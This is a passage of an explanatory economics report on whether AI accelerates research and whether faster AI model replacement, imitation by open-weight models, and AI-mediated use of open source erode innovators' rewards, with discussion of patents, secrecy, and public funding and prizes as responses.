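But a long wait does not by itself limit the number of new drugs. If AI found ten times as many good candidates and companies tested them all at once, ten times as many drugs would reach patients each year after the eight years. AI could also choose candidates that fail less often, so the same number of trials would produce more drugs. The lasting limit is the capacity to run trials, which need patients, doctors and money. AI could therefore speed up medicine a great deal in the long run but have almost no visible effect for years.

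Rentosertib, which is in Phase 3, shows that AI can help find a drug good enough to reach a late trial, but one drug cannot establish whether AI has sped up drug research. To measure a speed-up, researchers would need to compare the time, cost and failure rate of many AI-discovered drugs with those of similar drugs found in other ways.

Outside the AI companies, scientists seem to use AI mostly for the parts of their work that don't need a laboratory. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists in seven fields. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, more often when a request needed more expertise.

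In a survey of scientists, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists, and the survey's three authors all work for OpenAI. Saving time on reading and writing speeds up discovery only to the extent that scientists can use that time for the slower steps of research.

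The contrast between fields fits the theory of bottlenecks. How long a test takes and how many tests can run at once matter more than whether a field needs physical experiments. A computer can check some proofs in minutes, a clinical trial takes years, and AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but need expensive chips. The measured speed-ups follow the same order, although a count of solved problems and a capability index are on different scales. Part of the contrast may also arise because it is easier for AI companies to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check.

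### Why productivity statistics reveal little

If AI has sped up research throughout the economy, productivity should eventually grow faster. So far, most firms have noticed no effect, according to the executive survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Even a large acceleration in AI research and mathematics would be hard to see in national statistics. Suppose a tenth of America's usual 1.2 percent productivity growth comes from fields where AI has doubled the pace of discovery, and firms adopt each discovery at once. Growth would then rise to 1.32 percent, a change that ordinary year-to-year variation could hide. In practice, firms take years to turn discoveries into products, so the effect by late 2026 would be even smaller.

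For the same reason, flat productivity is weak evidence that AI has failed to speed up research. A sudden rise would also be ambiguous, because firms can raise output per worker by using existing AI for ordinary office work, without any new discoveries.

AI companies' sales respond sooner, but they can mislead too. Todd (2026) finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. The combined growth rate rose without either OpenAI or Anthropic speeding up, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

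## Whether innovators already earn less from what they create

The argument that faster invention discourages research depends on innovations losing their earning power quickly, and AI models offer a direct test of this. A trained model does not wear out. One from 2024 answers a question today exactly as it did when it was new, so if it loses value, it is because customers have found alternatives they prefer. The test has to follow individual models, because an AI company's revenue can grow several-fold a year even if each model earns money only briefly.

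### How quickly a model loses its share of sales

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured this loss on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every large AI developer (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*). Its customers mostly build applications on AI models. They pay for each token (a short piece of text) that a model reads or writes, and they can switch models by changing one name in their software. They can also choose a fallback model for when the first is unavailable or unsuitable (*Demand for LLMs*, 2025).

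Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly sales of 358 models from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, mostly from archived copies of OpenRouter's public rankings. They treated every new version as a separate model, because its abilities are fixed on release. They classed 62 as *frontier* models, meaning each was among the most capable tenth of models on sale when it was released.

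The typical frontier model's share of the marketplace's revenue began to fall four weeks after launch, when customers had had time to adopt it. It fell by half in the next twelve weeks and by three-quarters in twenty. After a year it had fallen by about 96 percent. By comparison, the statisticians who compile the American national accounts assume that software loses 33 to 55 percent of its value a year.

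OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the market, since its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use the developers' own apps. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to change models more slowly, because they have to test each new one and adapt their systems to it. People who use the developers' apps may change just as fast as OpenRouter's customers, as developers usually move everyone to a new model on release. The 96 percent figure therefore describes customers who can easily switch, and the rate for the whole market could be considerably lower.

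Many of these customers do leave. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 6 to 13 percent of new accounts at five leading providers on OpenRouter were still active in their twelfth week, although some users probably only wanted to try a model.

### What drives the decline

To find out who gained the lost share, Zhang and colleagues examined 28 frontier models that were still on sale after a year. Rivals' newer models accounted for 84 percent of the decline, and the developer's own newer models for 14 percent. If customers switch more readily between models from the same developer, the developer's own models account for about a third of the decline, but rivals remain the main cause.

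Models already on sale mostly kept their prices and lost their customers, so price cuts explain almost none of the loss. The price of a given level of capability fell by 71 percent a year, but only because new models offered more for the money.

The figure for rivals depends on the assumption that a model's appeal to buyers stays constant after 26 weeks. With cut-offs between 12 and 45 weeks, rivals account for 76 to 90 percent of the decline, but with a cut-off of 52 weeks, only 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues could not settle the matter by looking at individual releases either. Comparable rivals arrived more than once every two weeks, which left hardly any quiet periods for comparison, and a model's losses did not depend on how good the newcomer was.

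Their theory of demand also gives a formula for the rate of decline:

loss rate = buyers' sensitivity to capability × (1 − the model's own share) × yearly improvement in the best models

The estimated sensitivity is 2.74, so a model one standard deviation more capable than another gets about fifteen times the other's share, other things equal. The best models improved by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and the average frontier model had a share of 1.6 percent. These figures imply a loss rate of 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or 2.78 a year. A share that shrinks continuously at that rate falls to 6 percent of its starting level after a year. The 28 models actually lost share to other products at a rate of 2.56 a year, which would leave 8 percent.

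The formula also predicts that models lose share fastest where buyers care most about capability. The table compares the predicted and measured declines for several uses, with shares counted in tokens instead of revenue.

| Use | Part of classified traffic | Weeks to lose half the share, predicted | Weeks to lose half the share, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 12 | 9 |
| Technology | 22% | 17 | 14 |
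| Science | 10% | 18 | 15 |
| Role-play | 10% | 18 | 29 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 15 | 19 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 26 | 22 |
| Translation | 0.9% | 22 | No measurable loss |

The predictions are about right on average but poor for role-play and translation, where customers keep adopting a model for most of its first year. They were also right on average for models released after the period Zhang and colleagues used to estimate customers' sensitivity, though the margin of error was wide.

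If the formula is right, faster AI research directly causes existing AI models to lose share faster. METR thinks Anthropic may have roughly doubled its pace of improvement. If every developer did the same, the loss rate would double, and a frontier model would lose half its share in about six and a half weeks instead of thirteen. But buyers were about a fifth less sensitive to capability after May 2025 than before, possibly because most traffic had moved to a few models of similar quality, and this lower sensitivity has slowed the loss. The data therefore show that models are replaced quickly, but not that AI's contribution to research has sped up their replacement.

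### What a short-lived model is worth

A model can lose most of its market share without losing revenue if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year. A model that kept one-twelfth of its share would therefore have earned as much at the end of the year as at the start. The 28 models still on sale after a year came close to that, as their revenue fell by a median of 8 percent.

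That figure probably overstates how durable models are. It leaves out models that developers withdrew within a year, and a different definition of the frontier gives a fall of 39 percent. OpenRouter has also grown faster than the companies whose models it sells. Zhang and colleagues estimate that total revenue grew about threefold a year at OpenAI and about 4.5-fold at Anthropic. If the market had grown at those rates, the median model's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent. Todd's estimate for Anthropic, about tenfold a year, would imply a fall of only about a quarter.

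The earlier formula for the value of an innovation, V = π ÷ (r + z − g), combines the two rates, where z is the rate at which a model loses share and g is the growth rate of the whole market. A model loses its profit gradually instead of all at once, but this does not change its expected value. Zhang and colleagues' central estimate of z is 3.2 a year, and they use an interest rate (r) of 10 percent.

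The table shows what a model would be worth if, four weeks after launch, it was earning profit at a rate of $100 million a year. The last column uses the sales path that Zhang and colleagues measured, including the launch weeks, instead of a constant rate of decline.

| Growth of the market in a year | Value by the formula | Value from the measured sales path |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30 million | $40 million |
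| 2.7-fold | $43 million | $53 million |
| 4.5-fold | $56 million | $65 million |
| About twelvefold | $130 million | $120 million |

With a replacement rate of 10 percent and no market growth, the same profit would be worth $500 million. If profit instead fell for ever by 8 percent a year, the rate at which revenue fell for the surviving models, the formula would give more than $500 million. But no market can keep growing twelvefold every year, and developers typically stop serving a model after sixteen months. Sixteen months of nearly constant profit is worth about $120 million.

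A frontier model therefore has to recover its development cost very quickly. If 60 percent of revenue is left after the cost of running the model, then a month after launch it must be earning revenue at a yearly rate of about three times its development cost. For a training run that costs between $100 million and $1 billion, that is roughly $300 million to $3 billion a year.

Zhang and colleagues could compare earnings with training costs for only ten models, mostly using uncertain estimates. The median model earned 2.6 times the cost of its final training run, and the models ranged from 0.1 to 28 times. In 2025, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on computing power for research as on the final training runs of the models they released, so a model can earn back the cost of its final run and still cover only a small part of the research behind it.

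Some of that research keeps its value for longer, because a developer can reuse its data, methods and software in the next model. When a release put a developer ahead of its main competitors, the developer's lead typically halved in twelve to seventeen months. This estimate is rough, and one version of it is consistent with anything from six months to four years.

A developer's market position can also last much longer than any of its models. Anthropic had the largest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, although newer models repeatedly replaced its older ones. Unlike incumbents in the basic theory of creative destruction, a leading firm in this market can replace its own products and keep its customers. Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that a leading developer that stopped releasing models would lose 87 percent of its share within a year. Fast replacement therefore gives it a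 strong reason to keep doing research, even though each result earns money only briefly.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

A developer may also lose profits to *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how far they lag behind closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

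The lag has no clear trend. It was 71 days when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for download in November 2026. Epoch AI's own index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Public scores may therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Closed developers may also have reached the same level earlier with models they had not released.

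A similar test score does not make one model a perfect copy of another, and some customers stay when an open-weight model catches up. Zhang and colleagues' loss rate already includes the customers who leave. If imitation instead wiped out all of an innovator's profit after three months, the value of the $100 million innovation in the earlier example would fall to about $4 million.

Other closed models seem to be a larger threat to a closed developer than open-weight models are. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if every closed developer stopped improving its models, each would lose about 41 percent of its share in a year to open-weight models and other alternatives. A developer that stopped alone would lose more than twice as much.

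Cheap imitation has not led to a general price war. In January 2025, DeepSeek's models cost about a tenth as much as leading closed ones. Over the following weeks, prices for the models that were most expensive relative to DeepSeek's fell by only about 9 percent on average. Newer imitators also charge more. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot priced Kimi K3 as a frontier product. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on one index, compared with 58 for Opus.

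*Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) suggests why a downloadable model does not immediately destroy a closed developer's business. A competitor also needs chips, private training data and systems that can serve many customers reliably. Open-weight developers might also stop giving their models away as they approach the frontier. But established companies hold the chips, data and systems, so a small company that invented a better training method could have much more trouble profiting from it.

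### Research spending has risen anyway

OpenAI's spending on computing power for research rose from about $4 billion in 2024 to $8.3 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from about $1.5 billion to $4.1 billion. Zhang and colleagues give these figures, which Epoch AI compiled from company statements and press reports. Research spending should have fallen if short product lives and imitation had already removed the reason to do it.

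The figures end in 2025, but there are signs that spending kept rising. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI, valued at list prices, rose about fourfold between mid-August and October 2026, although this covers only one part of research.

Rising spending shows that the companies and their investors still expect research to pay, but they could be wrong. After paying for the computing power that served its users, including those on free plans, OpenAI had about $3.6 billion of revenue left in 2025. That was less than half of what it spent on computing power for research, and it also had to pay salaries and other costs. Anthropic had about $1.5 billion left, also less than half of its own spending on research computing. Both companies therefore depended on outside money, and their research could shrink quickly if investors lost confidence in future profits.

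Much of this spending also replaces models that competitors have made obsolete. If investment in models grows by 65 to 170 percent a year and models lose value at Zhang and colleagues' central rate, only 14 to 24 percent of the investment adds to the total value of the developers' models. Customers don't bear the same loss because they can switch to the better model.

### Whether companies invest too much or too little

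Zhang and colleagues also ask whether business stealing makes AI companies invest too much. It does if the profit that a company takes from rivals by improving its model is larger than the gain to customers that the company leaves out of account. If the stolen profit is smaller, the company invests too little. In the model, the ratio is

stolen profit ÷ customers' uncounted gain = (1 − s0 − s) ÷ (1 − s)

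Here s is the share of one leading developer, and s0 is the share of open-weight models and other alternatives outside the main race. With three leading developers at 27 percent each and the alternatives at 19 percent, the ratio is 0.54 ÷ 0.73, or 0.74. The leading developers therefore invest too little. A planner who counted everyone's gains would value a small improvement 17 percent more than a leading developer does.

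The ratio is below one because some customers come from alternatives that earn no profit, so their gain from the better model takes no profit from rivals. If open-weight models took a larger share of the market, companies would capture even less of the benefit from their improvements. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the ratio would fall to 0.51 if the recent narrowing of the capability gap had its full effect on market shares.

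The result depends on several strong assumptions. It assumes that rivals do not change their research plans when one company improves its model, and that a better model draws customers from every alternative in proportion to that alternative's share. It also assumes that companies set the prices that maximize their profits. This pricing assumption fits poorly with the main estimate of how customers respond to prices, because the estimated response is so weak that companies could earn more by charging more. Zhang and colleagues think this estimate is probably too low. Their other estimates are higher, and all of them still imply too little investment.

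They relax the assumption about rivals in a simulated race between two companies. When a release costs 0.6 percent of the market's annual revenue, each company releases four models a year, while the planner would choose six or twelve, depending on how much weight it gives customers' gains. But at some release costs, the simulation does not settle into a stable pattern.

The calculation also leaves out harm to people who are neither customers nor competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race in which AI companies share a risk of disaster and each has too little reason to consider the danger it creates for everyone else. A planner who weighed that risk might prefer a slower race even if companies received too little of the commercial benefit.

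### When people use an innovation but its maker earns less

AI can lower an innovator's reward even when nothing replaces or copies the innovation. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) studies the people who maintain open-source software, which anyone can use for free. Many of these maintainers earn money or recognition because users visit their websites, where they may buy a paid add-on, hire the maintainer as a consultant or report a fault. In *vibe coding*, a person describes a program to an AI agent, which chooses and combines the components, so the person may never learn whose software the agent used.

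Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for designing web pages, is their main example. Downloads have risen steadily, but its creator reported in 2026 that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40 percent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 percent. This is one project, and other causes may have contributed to these declines.

The evidence is better that people ask one another fewer questions. A study that Koren and colleagues cite found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar websites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Lower activity may reduce recognition for people who answer questions, but it does not measure what maintainers earn.

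Koren and colleagues model what could happen if maintainers' rewards came only from direct users. In the model, AI makes software cheaper to develop, because developers can build on existing components more easily, but it also reduces the reward for sharing the result. If 70 percent of use goes through AI agents, development costs fall by 12 percent and the reward per user falls by 70 percent. Fewer maintainers would start projects if that reward fell by more than about 11 percent.

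The number of shared projects therefore falls by 70 percent. New software also becomes more expensive to develop, since developers have fewer projects to build on. With Koren and colleagues' preferred numbers, their formulas imply that users are about 36 percent worse off, even though AI has made each project easier to use. If only developers used AI and everyone else still visited the projects' websites, AI would instead lead to more new projects and better software.

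The predicted collapse depends heavily on where maintainers' rewards come from. Organizations contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year to open-source software, mostly by letting employees work on it. A company that needs a component for its own products may keep paying for that work even if few people read the component's documentation. In the model, the number of new projects stays at its old level if at least 84 percent of maintainers' rewards do not depend on how people use the software. Koren and colleagues think many projects are well below that share, but they do not measure how maintainers' total earnings have changed.

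In theoretical computer science, the main reward for a discovery is credit from other researchers. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits each author to five submissions and requires a video of an author explaining the work. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty. They want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

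Both sets of rules respond to the large number of papers and do not measure researchers' incentives. STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 in earlier editions. But researchers may submit more papers because each takes less work, even if each earns them less credit.

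## Whether research would still be paid for if inventors earned less

Firms decide whether to pay for research by comparing what an invention will earn with what it will cost. If inventions earn less, firms will therefore stop paying for research only if costs fall by less than earnings.

### Value against cost

As before, firms enter research until it only breaks even. Economists call this the *free-entry condition*:

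value of a success = cost of an attempt ÷ chance of success

The right side is the expected cost of one success, including the cost of failed attempts. Only 13.8 percent of drugs that enter clinical trials are approved in the United States, according to *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*, an article from ITIF, a Washington think tank. If each attempt cost $100 million, a successful drug would have to be worth about $725 million.

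The earlier invention, which earns $15 million a year, is worth $100 million when the interest rate is 5 points above profit growth and the replacement rate is 10 percent a year. If it also costs $100 million, the research just breaks even. Now suppose AI cuts that cost to $10 million, but the invention also earns money for a shorter time.

| Fall in value | Value | Cost | Gain or loss | Average earning life that would cause this fall |
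|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million gain | 17 months |
| Tenfold | $10 million | $10 million | None | 8 months |
| Fiftyfold | $2 million | $10 million | $8 million loss | 7 weeks |

The fivefold case cannot last, because a $10 million gain attracts more firms. Inventions then replace one another sooner, until each is worth only $10 million, 90 percent less than before AI. Even so, new ones now arrive 14.5 times as often as before, and research spending on this product has risen from $10 million to $14.5 million a year, nearly all of the profit the product earns.

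In the fiftyfold case, nobody would start a new project. If rival inventors caused the fall in value, some would leave, inventions would be replaced more slowly, and the value would climb back to $10 million. But if copying or AI's own discoveries caused it, the value would stay low however many inventors gave up. Even with no rival inventors, this invention would not be worth its cost if copies arrived in less than about eight months on average. At the old cost of $100 million, the limit would have been ten years, so cheaper research lets inventors withstand much faster copying.

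The examples assume that AI makes the whole project cheaper. Suppose instead that $30 million of the original cost went to finding the idea and $70 million to testing it. If AI makes only the first part ten times cheaper, the project still costs $73 million, and it becomes unprofitable if its value falls by just over a quarter. The danger is greatest where AI makes copying easy but the inventor still has to pay for an expensive test that copiers can skip.

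### Interest rates and larger markets

Faster growth changes the value of an invention even if nobody copies or replaces it. It enlarges the market. But people who expect to be richer save less, which raises interest rates and makes future profits worth less today. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use a standard equation for the interest rate:

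interest rate = impatience + growth ÷ elasticity

The elasticity here is the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, which measures how readily people postpone spending when interest rates rise. If impatience is 1 percent and the elasticity is one, 1 percent growth implies a 2 percent interest rate, and 30 percent growth implies a 31 percent rate.

At an elasticity of one, faster profit growth and higher interest rates cancel out, as in the earlier example. Most estimates are lower. *GATE* (2025), the paper that sets out Epoch AI's growth model, cites an American average of 0.594, at which each extra point of growth adds about 1.7 points to the interest rate. So under standard preferences, the interest rate rises by more than profit growth does. The table shows the effect on the invention that earns $15 million a year.

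| Economic growth | Interest rate | Value if replacement takes 10 years on average | Value if it takes 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.4% | $121 million | $10.2 million |
| 10% | 17.8% | $84 million | $9.8 million |
| 30% | 51.5% | $48 million | $9.0 million |

High interest rates greatly reduce the value of inventions that earn money for a decade, but have very little effect on those that earn for only eight months. If AI shortens the life of most inventions, higher interest rates will add little to inventors' losses. They matter more for slow projects such as drug development, where years pass between the spending and the first sale.

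These values also assume that the first year's profit stays the same, but an invention launched later in the boom sells into a bigger economy from the start. If growth rises from 2 to 10 percent, the extra market size makes up for the higher interest rate on a new long-lived invention after about five years. If people do the research, their wages rise with the economy and cancel this gain, but the cost of AI researchers need not rise in the same way.

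The preferences behind this result could also change. *GATE* uses estimates in which the elasticity is about 0.13 higher in a country twice as rich, so three doublings of income might bring it close to one. Chow and colleagues also note that new kinds of goods could keep people eager to spend in the future, in which case growth would not raise interest rates. This might happen in an economy with many new inventions.

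The evidence on interest rates is mixed. Chow and colleagues show that high long-term real rates have tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. But Andrews and Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, find that long-term American bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Investors may not have expected faster growth, or they may have become less certain about it and bought bonds for safety.

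*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which the second effect is very strong. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe investments falls to near zero. That would not make research cheap to finance, because the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 percent in the same model, and research as an investment is usually closer to a share than to a government bond.

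Investors could also put their money into machines instead of research. Trammell and Korinek point out that once machines can build machines, the interest rate has to match the return on building them. If a machine could build 0.3 of another machine in a year, an investor could earn about 30 percent a year without funding any research.

### How little inventors keep already

William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had captured 2.2 percent of the surplus from innovation since the Second World War. Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004) explains the surplus as roughly the value to society beyond what the innovations cost. Consumers got nearly all the rest of the surplus, through better and cheaper products.

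The figure combines two estimates, that innovators at first keep about 7 percent of the gain and that competition erodes their profit by about 20 percent a year. If we discount future gains at 9 percent a year, the share innovators keep over time is 7 × 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20), or 2.2 percent. If profits instead eroded as fast as AI models now lose market share, the same formula would give about 0.2 percent.

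In 2020, Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers estimated what society gets for its research money by supposing that the United States stopped all research for one year and lost that year's productivity growth. Output would then be 1.8 percent lower in every later year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that loss is worth 36 percent of a year's output, while the research would have cost about 2.7 percent. Each dollar of research therefore returns about $13.

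This simple version credits research with all productivity growth and assumes that ideas bring benefits immediately. After allowing for delays and the investment needed to put ideas to use, Jones and Summers found it hard to get an estimate below $4 per dollar. Counting better health or benefits to other countries could raise the estimate above $20. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) gives a similar range, from £5 to £20 per pound.

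Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, followed 1,985 American companies and separated two effects of other firms' research. Research by firms with similar technology raised a company's value by more than research by firms selling similar products lowered it. An extra dollar of research returned 57.7 percent to society and 13.6 percent to the company that paid for it. The ratio of the two returns was about 4, up from about 3 in the earlier study they updated.

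The gap between social and private returns may be smaller than this, because firms pay to license some of the technology that looks like a free benefit to them. *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D* (Arqué-Castells and Spulber, 2022) finds that the gap shrinks once these deals are counted.

### Why the gap has not stopped growth

Research can be worth funding for a company that keeps only a small share of the value it creates, as long as the company covers its costs. A return of 13.6 percent is a good reason to invest even if society earns four times as much, and an inventor who keeps 2 percent of a billion-dollar surplus still makes $20 million. The gap between private and social returns prevents many worthwhile projects from starting, which slows growth, but the projects that do start are enough to sustain it.

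Later inventors also benefit from the value that earlier inventors fail to capture, because they can use earlier ideas without paying for them. If they had to pay the full value of every idea they built on, follow-on research would cost far more.

Competition from other researchers has not deterred companies from doing research either. Lucking and colleagues find that when a company's product rivals have 10 percent more accumulated research, the company spends about 5 percent more on research relative to its sales. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that companies innovate to stay ahead. Some research never depended on profit, because governments and universities paid for it or the researcher wanted recognition.

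Research might still not survive a much larger fall in rewards. The historical return of 13.6 percent could drop somewhat and still attract investors, but if rewards halved and the cost of research stayed the same, a typical marginal project would earn less than investors could get elsewhere. Research would then need other kinds of protection or payment.

### Patents when AI does the inventing

A patent lasts up to twenty years and stops other people from using the invention without permission, even if they find it independently, which makes it the most direct defence against fast copying. But it does not stop a rival from selling something better. An American application also usually takes more than two years, so an invention that stayed competitive for only eight months would be obsolete before its patent was granted.

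Patent rules also require a human inventor. An American appeals court confirmed this in 2022, when it rejected an application by Stephen Thaler that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. Guidance that the US patent office issued in November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person can use as much AI as they like but must have conceived the invention, with a definite idea of the complete, working invention in mind. The 2025 guidance replaced a 2024 version based on whether a person had contributed significantly to what the AI produced.

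The European Patent Office rejected Thaler's applications too, and its appeal board held in 2021 that an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. The office does not check whether the named person made the invention, though someone with a better claim can go to a national court. A company can therefore name an employee as the inventor more easily in Europe than in the United States, where it risks losing the patent if it names the wrong person.

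The American rule gives the least protection to research done mostly by AI. If an AI system finds a drug that no person conceived, the drug may not qualify for a patent, even though its trials cost as much as ever. Companies can respond by keeping a person involved in conceiving the drug, but that puts a human step back into a process that AI could otherwise do alone.

To be patented, an invention must also not be obvious to a skilled person in the field. If such a person could find it in an afternoon with ordinary AI tools, a patent office might eventually call it obvious and refuse the patent. This would do little harm where the whole invention is cheap to develop and so needs little protection, but more where the idea is easy to find and proving that it works is expensive.

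### Secrecy, head starts and other assets

Many companies already rely on defences other than patents. In a 1994 survey of American manufacturers, Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh found that companies in most industries rated secrecy and a head start as more effective than patents. Neither requires an application or a human inventor, and both take effect immediately.

A head start is worth only what the product earns before rivals arrive. At $15 million a year, a product earns less than $4 million in three months, which does not cover even the reduced cost of $10 million. Secrecy does not protect against someone who makes the same discovery independently, which becomes more likely if competitors put similar questions to similar AI systems.

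*Complementary assets* are the other things a company needs to profit from an invention, such as factories, data, a sales force or customers' trust. These can outlast many inventions, so a drug company with a good trial network can earn money from one drug after another, even if each sells for only a short time. But an outsider with a good idea may have to sell it to a company that has such assets, as in AI, where they include chips and data. That company will pay little if its own AI can probably find something similar.

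### Replacing only your own inventions

A firm that owned every generation of a product would lose customers only to its own newer versions. It would have less incentive to innovate in one way, because it would have no rivals' profits to take. In the earlier example, where quality rises from 100 to 120, it would gain only one-sixth of the new profit, or $2.5 million of the $15 million a year. But it would keep that gain permanently, which at a 5 percent discount rate is worth $50 million.

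The improvement is worth $50 million to the permanent owner. An outsider who takes the whole $15 million a year until the next replacement gains more than that only if inventions last more than four years on average. If they last less than that, the permanent owner has more reason to innovate. When inventions last eight months, for example, the improvement is worth only $10 million to the outsider.

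AI development offers partial evidence that a continuing business keeps its value longer than a single product. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that the capability a developer carries into its next models lasts much longer than any single model. With an interest rate of 10 percent and no market growth, a dollar of yearly profit from that capability is worth 4 to 5.5 times as much as a dollar of yearly profit from a single model. However, developers do not disclose how they divide their spending between the two. When an old model loses customers, most of them also go to rivals rather than to the developer's own newer models.

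An owner secure from rivals can also delay research. Suppose an improvement costs $10 million now but will cost $5 million next year because AI keeps getting cheaper, and waiting a year means giving up $2.5 million in profit. The owner saves more than it loses, so it waits. A firm with rivals might lose the whole market in that time. The faster the cost of research falls, the stronger the reason to wait. The owner could also charge high prices and fees, as dominant platforms do.

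Very broad patents could create a similar arrangement without a single owner, by making later inventors pay earlier ones for improvements. But when invention is fast, the maker of a new product might owe fees to the holders of dozens of recent patents, and negotiating those fees could take longer than the product stays on the market.

### Public funding and prizes

Governments can pay for research even if no one profits from it for long, and their past spending seems to have been very worthwhile. ITIF's *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025) cites an estimated social return of 140 to 210 percent on American public research outside defence. The estimate comes from Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, who report in *The Social Returns to Public R&D* that this funding has a strong causal effect on private companies' productivity.

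Public research also tends to produce different kinds of results from private research. Dyevre (2024) finds that patents from publicly funded research are more than twice as likely as private ones to rely on scientific publications, and more likely to open new technological fields. Others can build on such results for years, but their discoverers would have the most trouble charging for them. If private rewards fell, more of this research would depend on public funding.

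Agencies often take most of a year to review a grant application, and by then AI may have answered the question or made the proposed method obsolete. Grants therefore suit data collection and basic science better than fast-moving products. The benefits also arrive slowly. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that fully funding the research increases in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act would raise American productivity by 0.2 to 0.4 percent after seven years or more.

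Prizes avoid the review, because the government pays only for a result. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation used a related method, committing $1.5 billion to subsidise a vaccine against pneumococcal disease for poorer countries. Manufacturers had to deliver doses to get the money.

But a prize has to be about the right size, which is hard to judge if costs are falling quickly. By the free-entry condition, a $100 million prize for something that costs $10 million to invent could attract ten teams, each with an equal chance of winning. If they all used similar AI and found the same answer, nine-tenths of their work would be wasted. A sponsor could lower the prize as costs fell, but inventors might then worry that it would shrink before they finished. Prizes also work only for results that somebody can describe in advance.

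The largest difficulty in replacing private research funding with public money is the amount needed. Companies pay for most American research, which cost about 2.7 percent of output in Jones and Summers's calculation. If private rewards collapsed and costs did not, the government would have to pay most of that sum every year to maintain the same amount of research. If AI cut the cost of research to a tenth, public funding could replace far more of what companies stopped doing.
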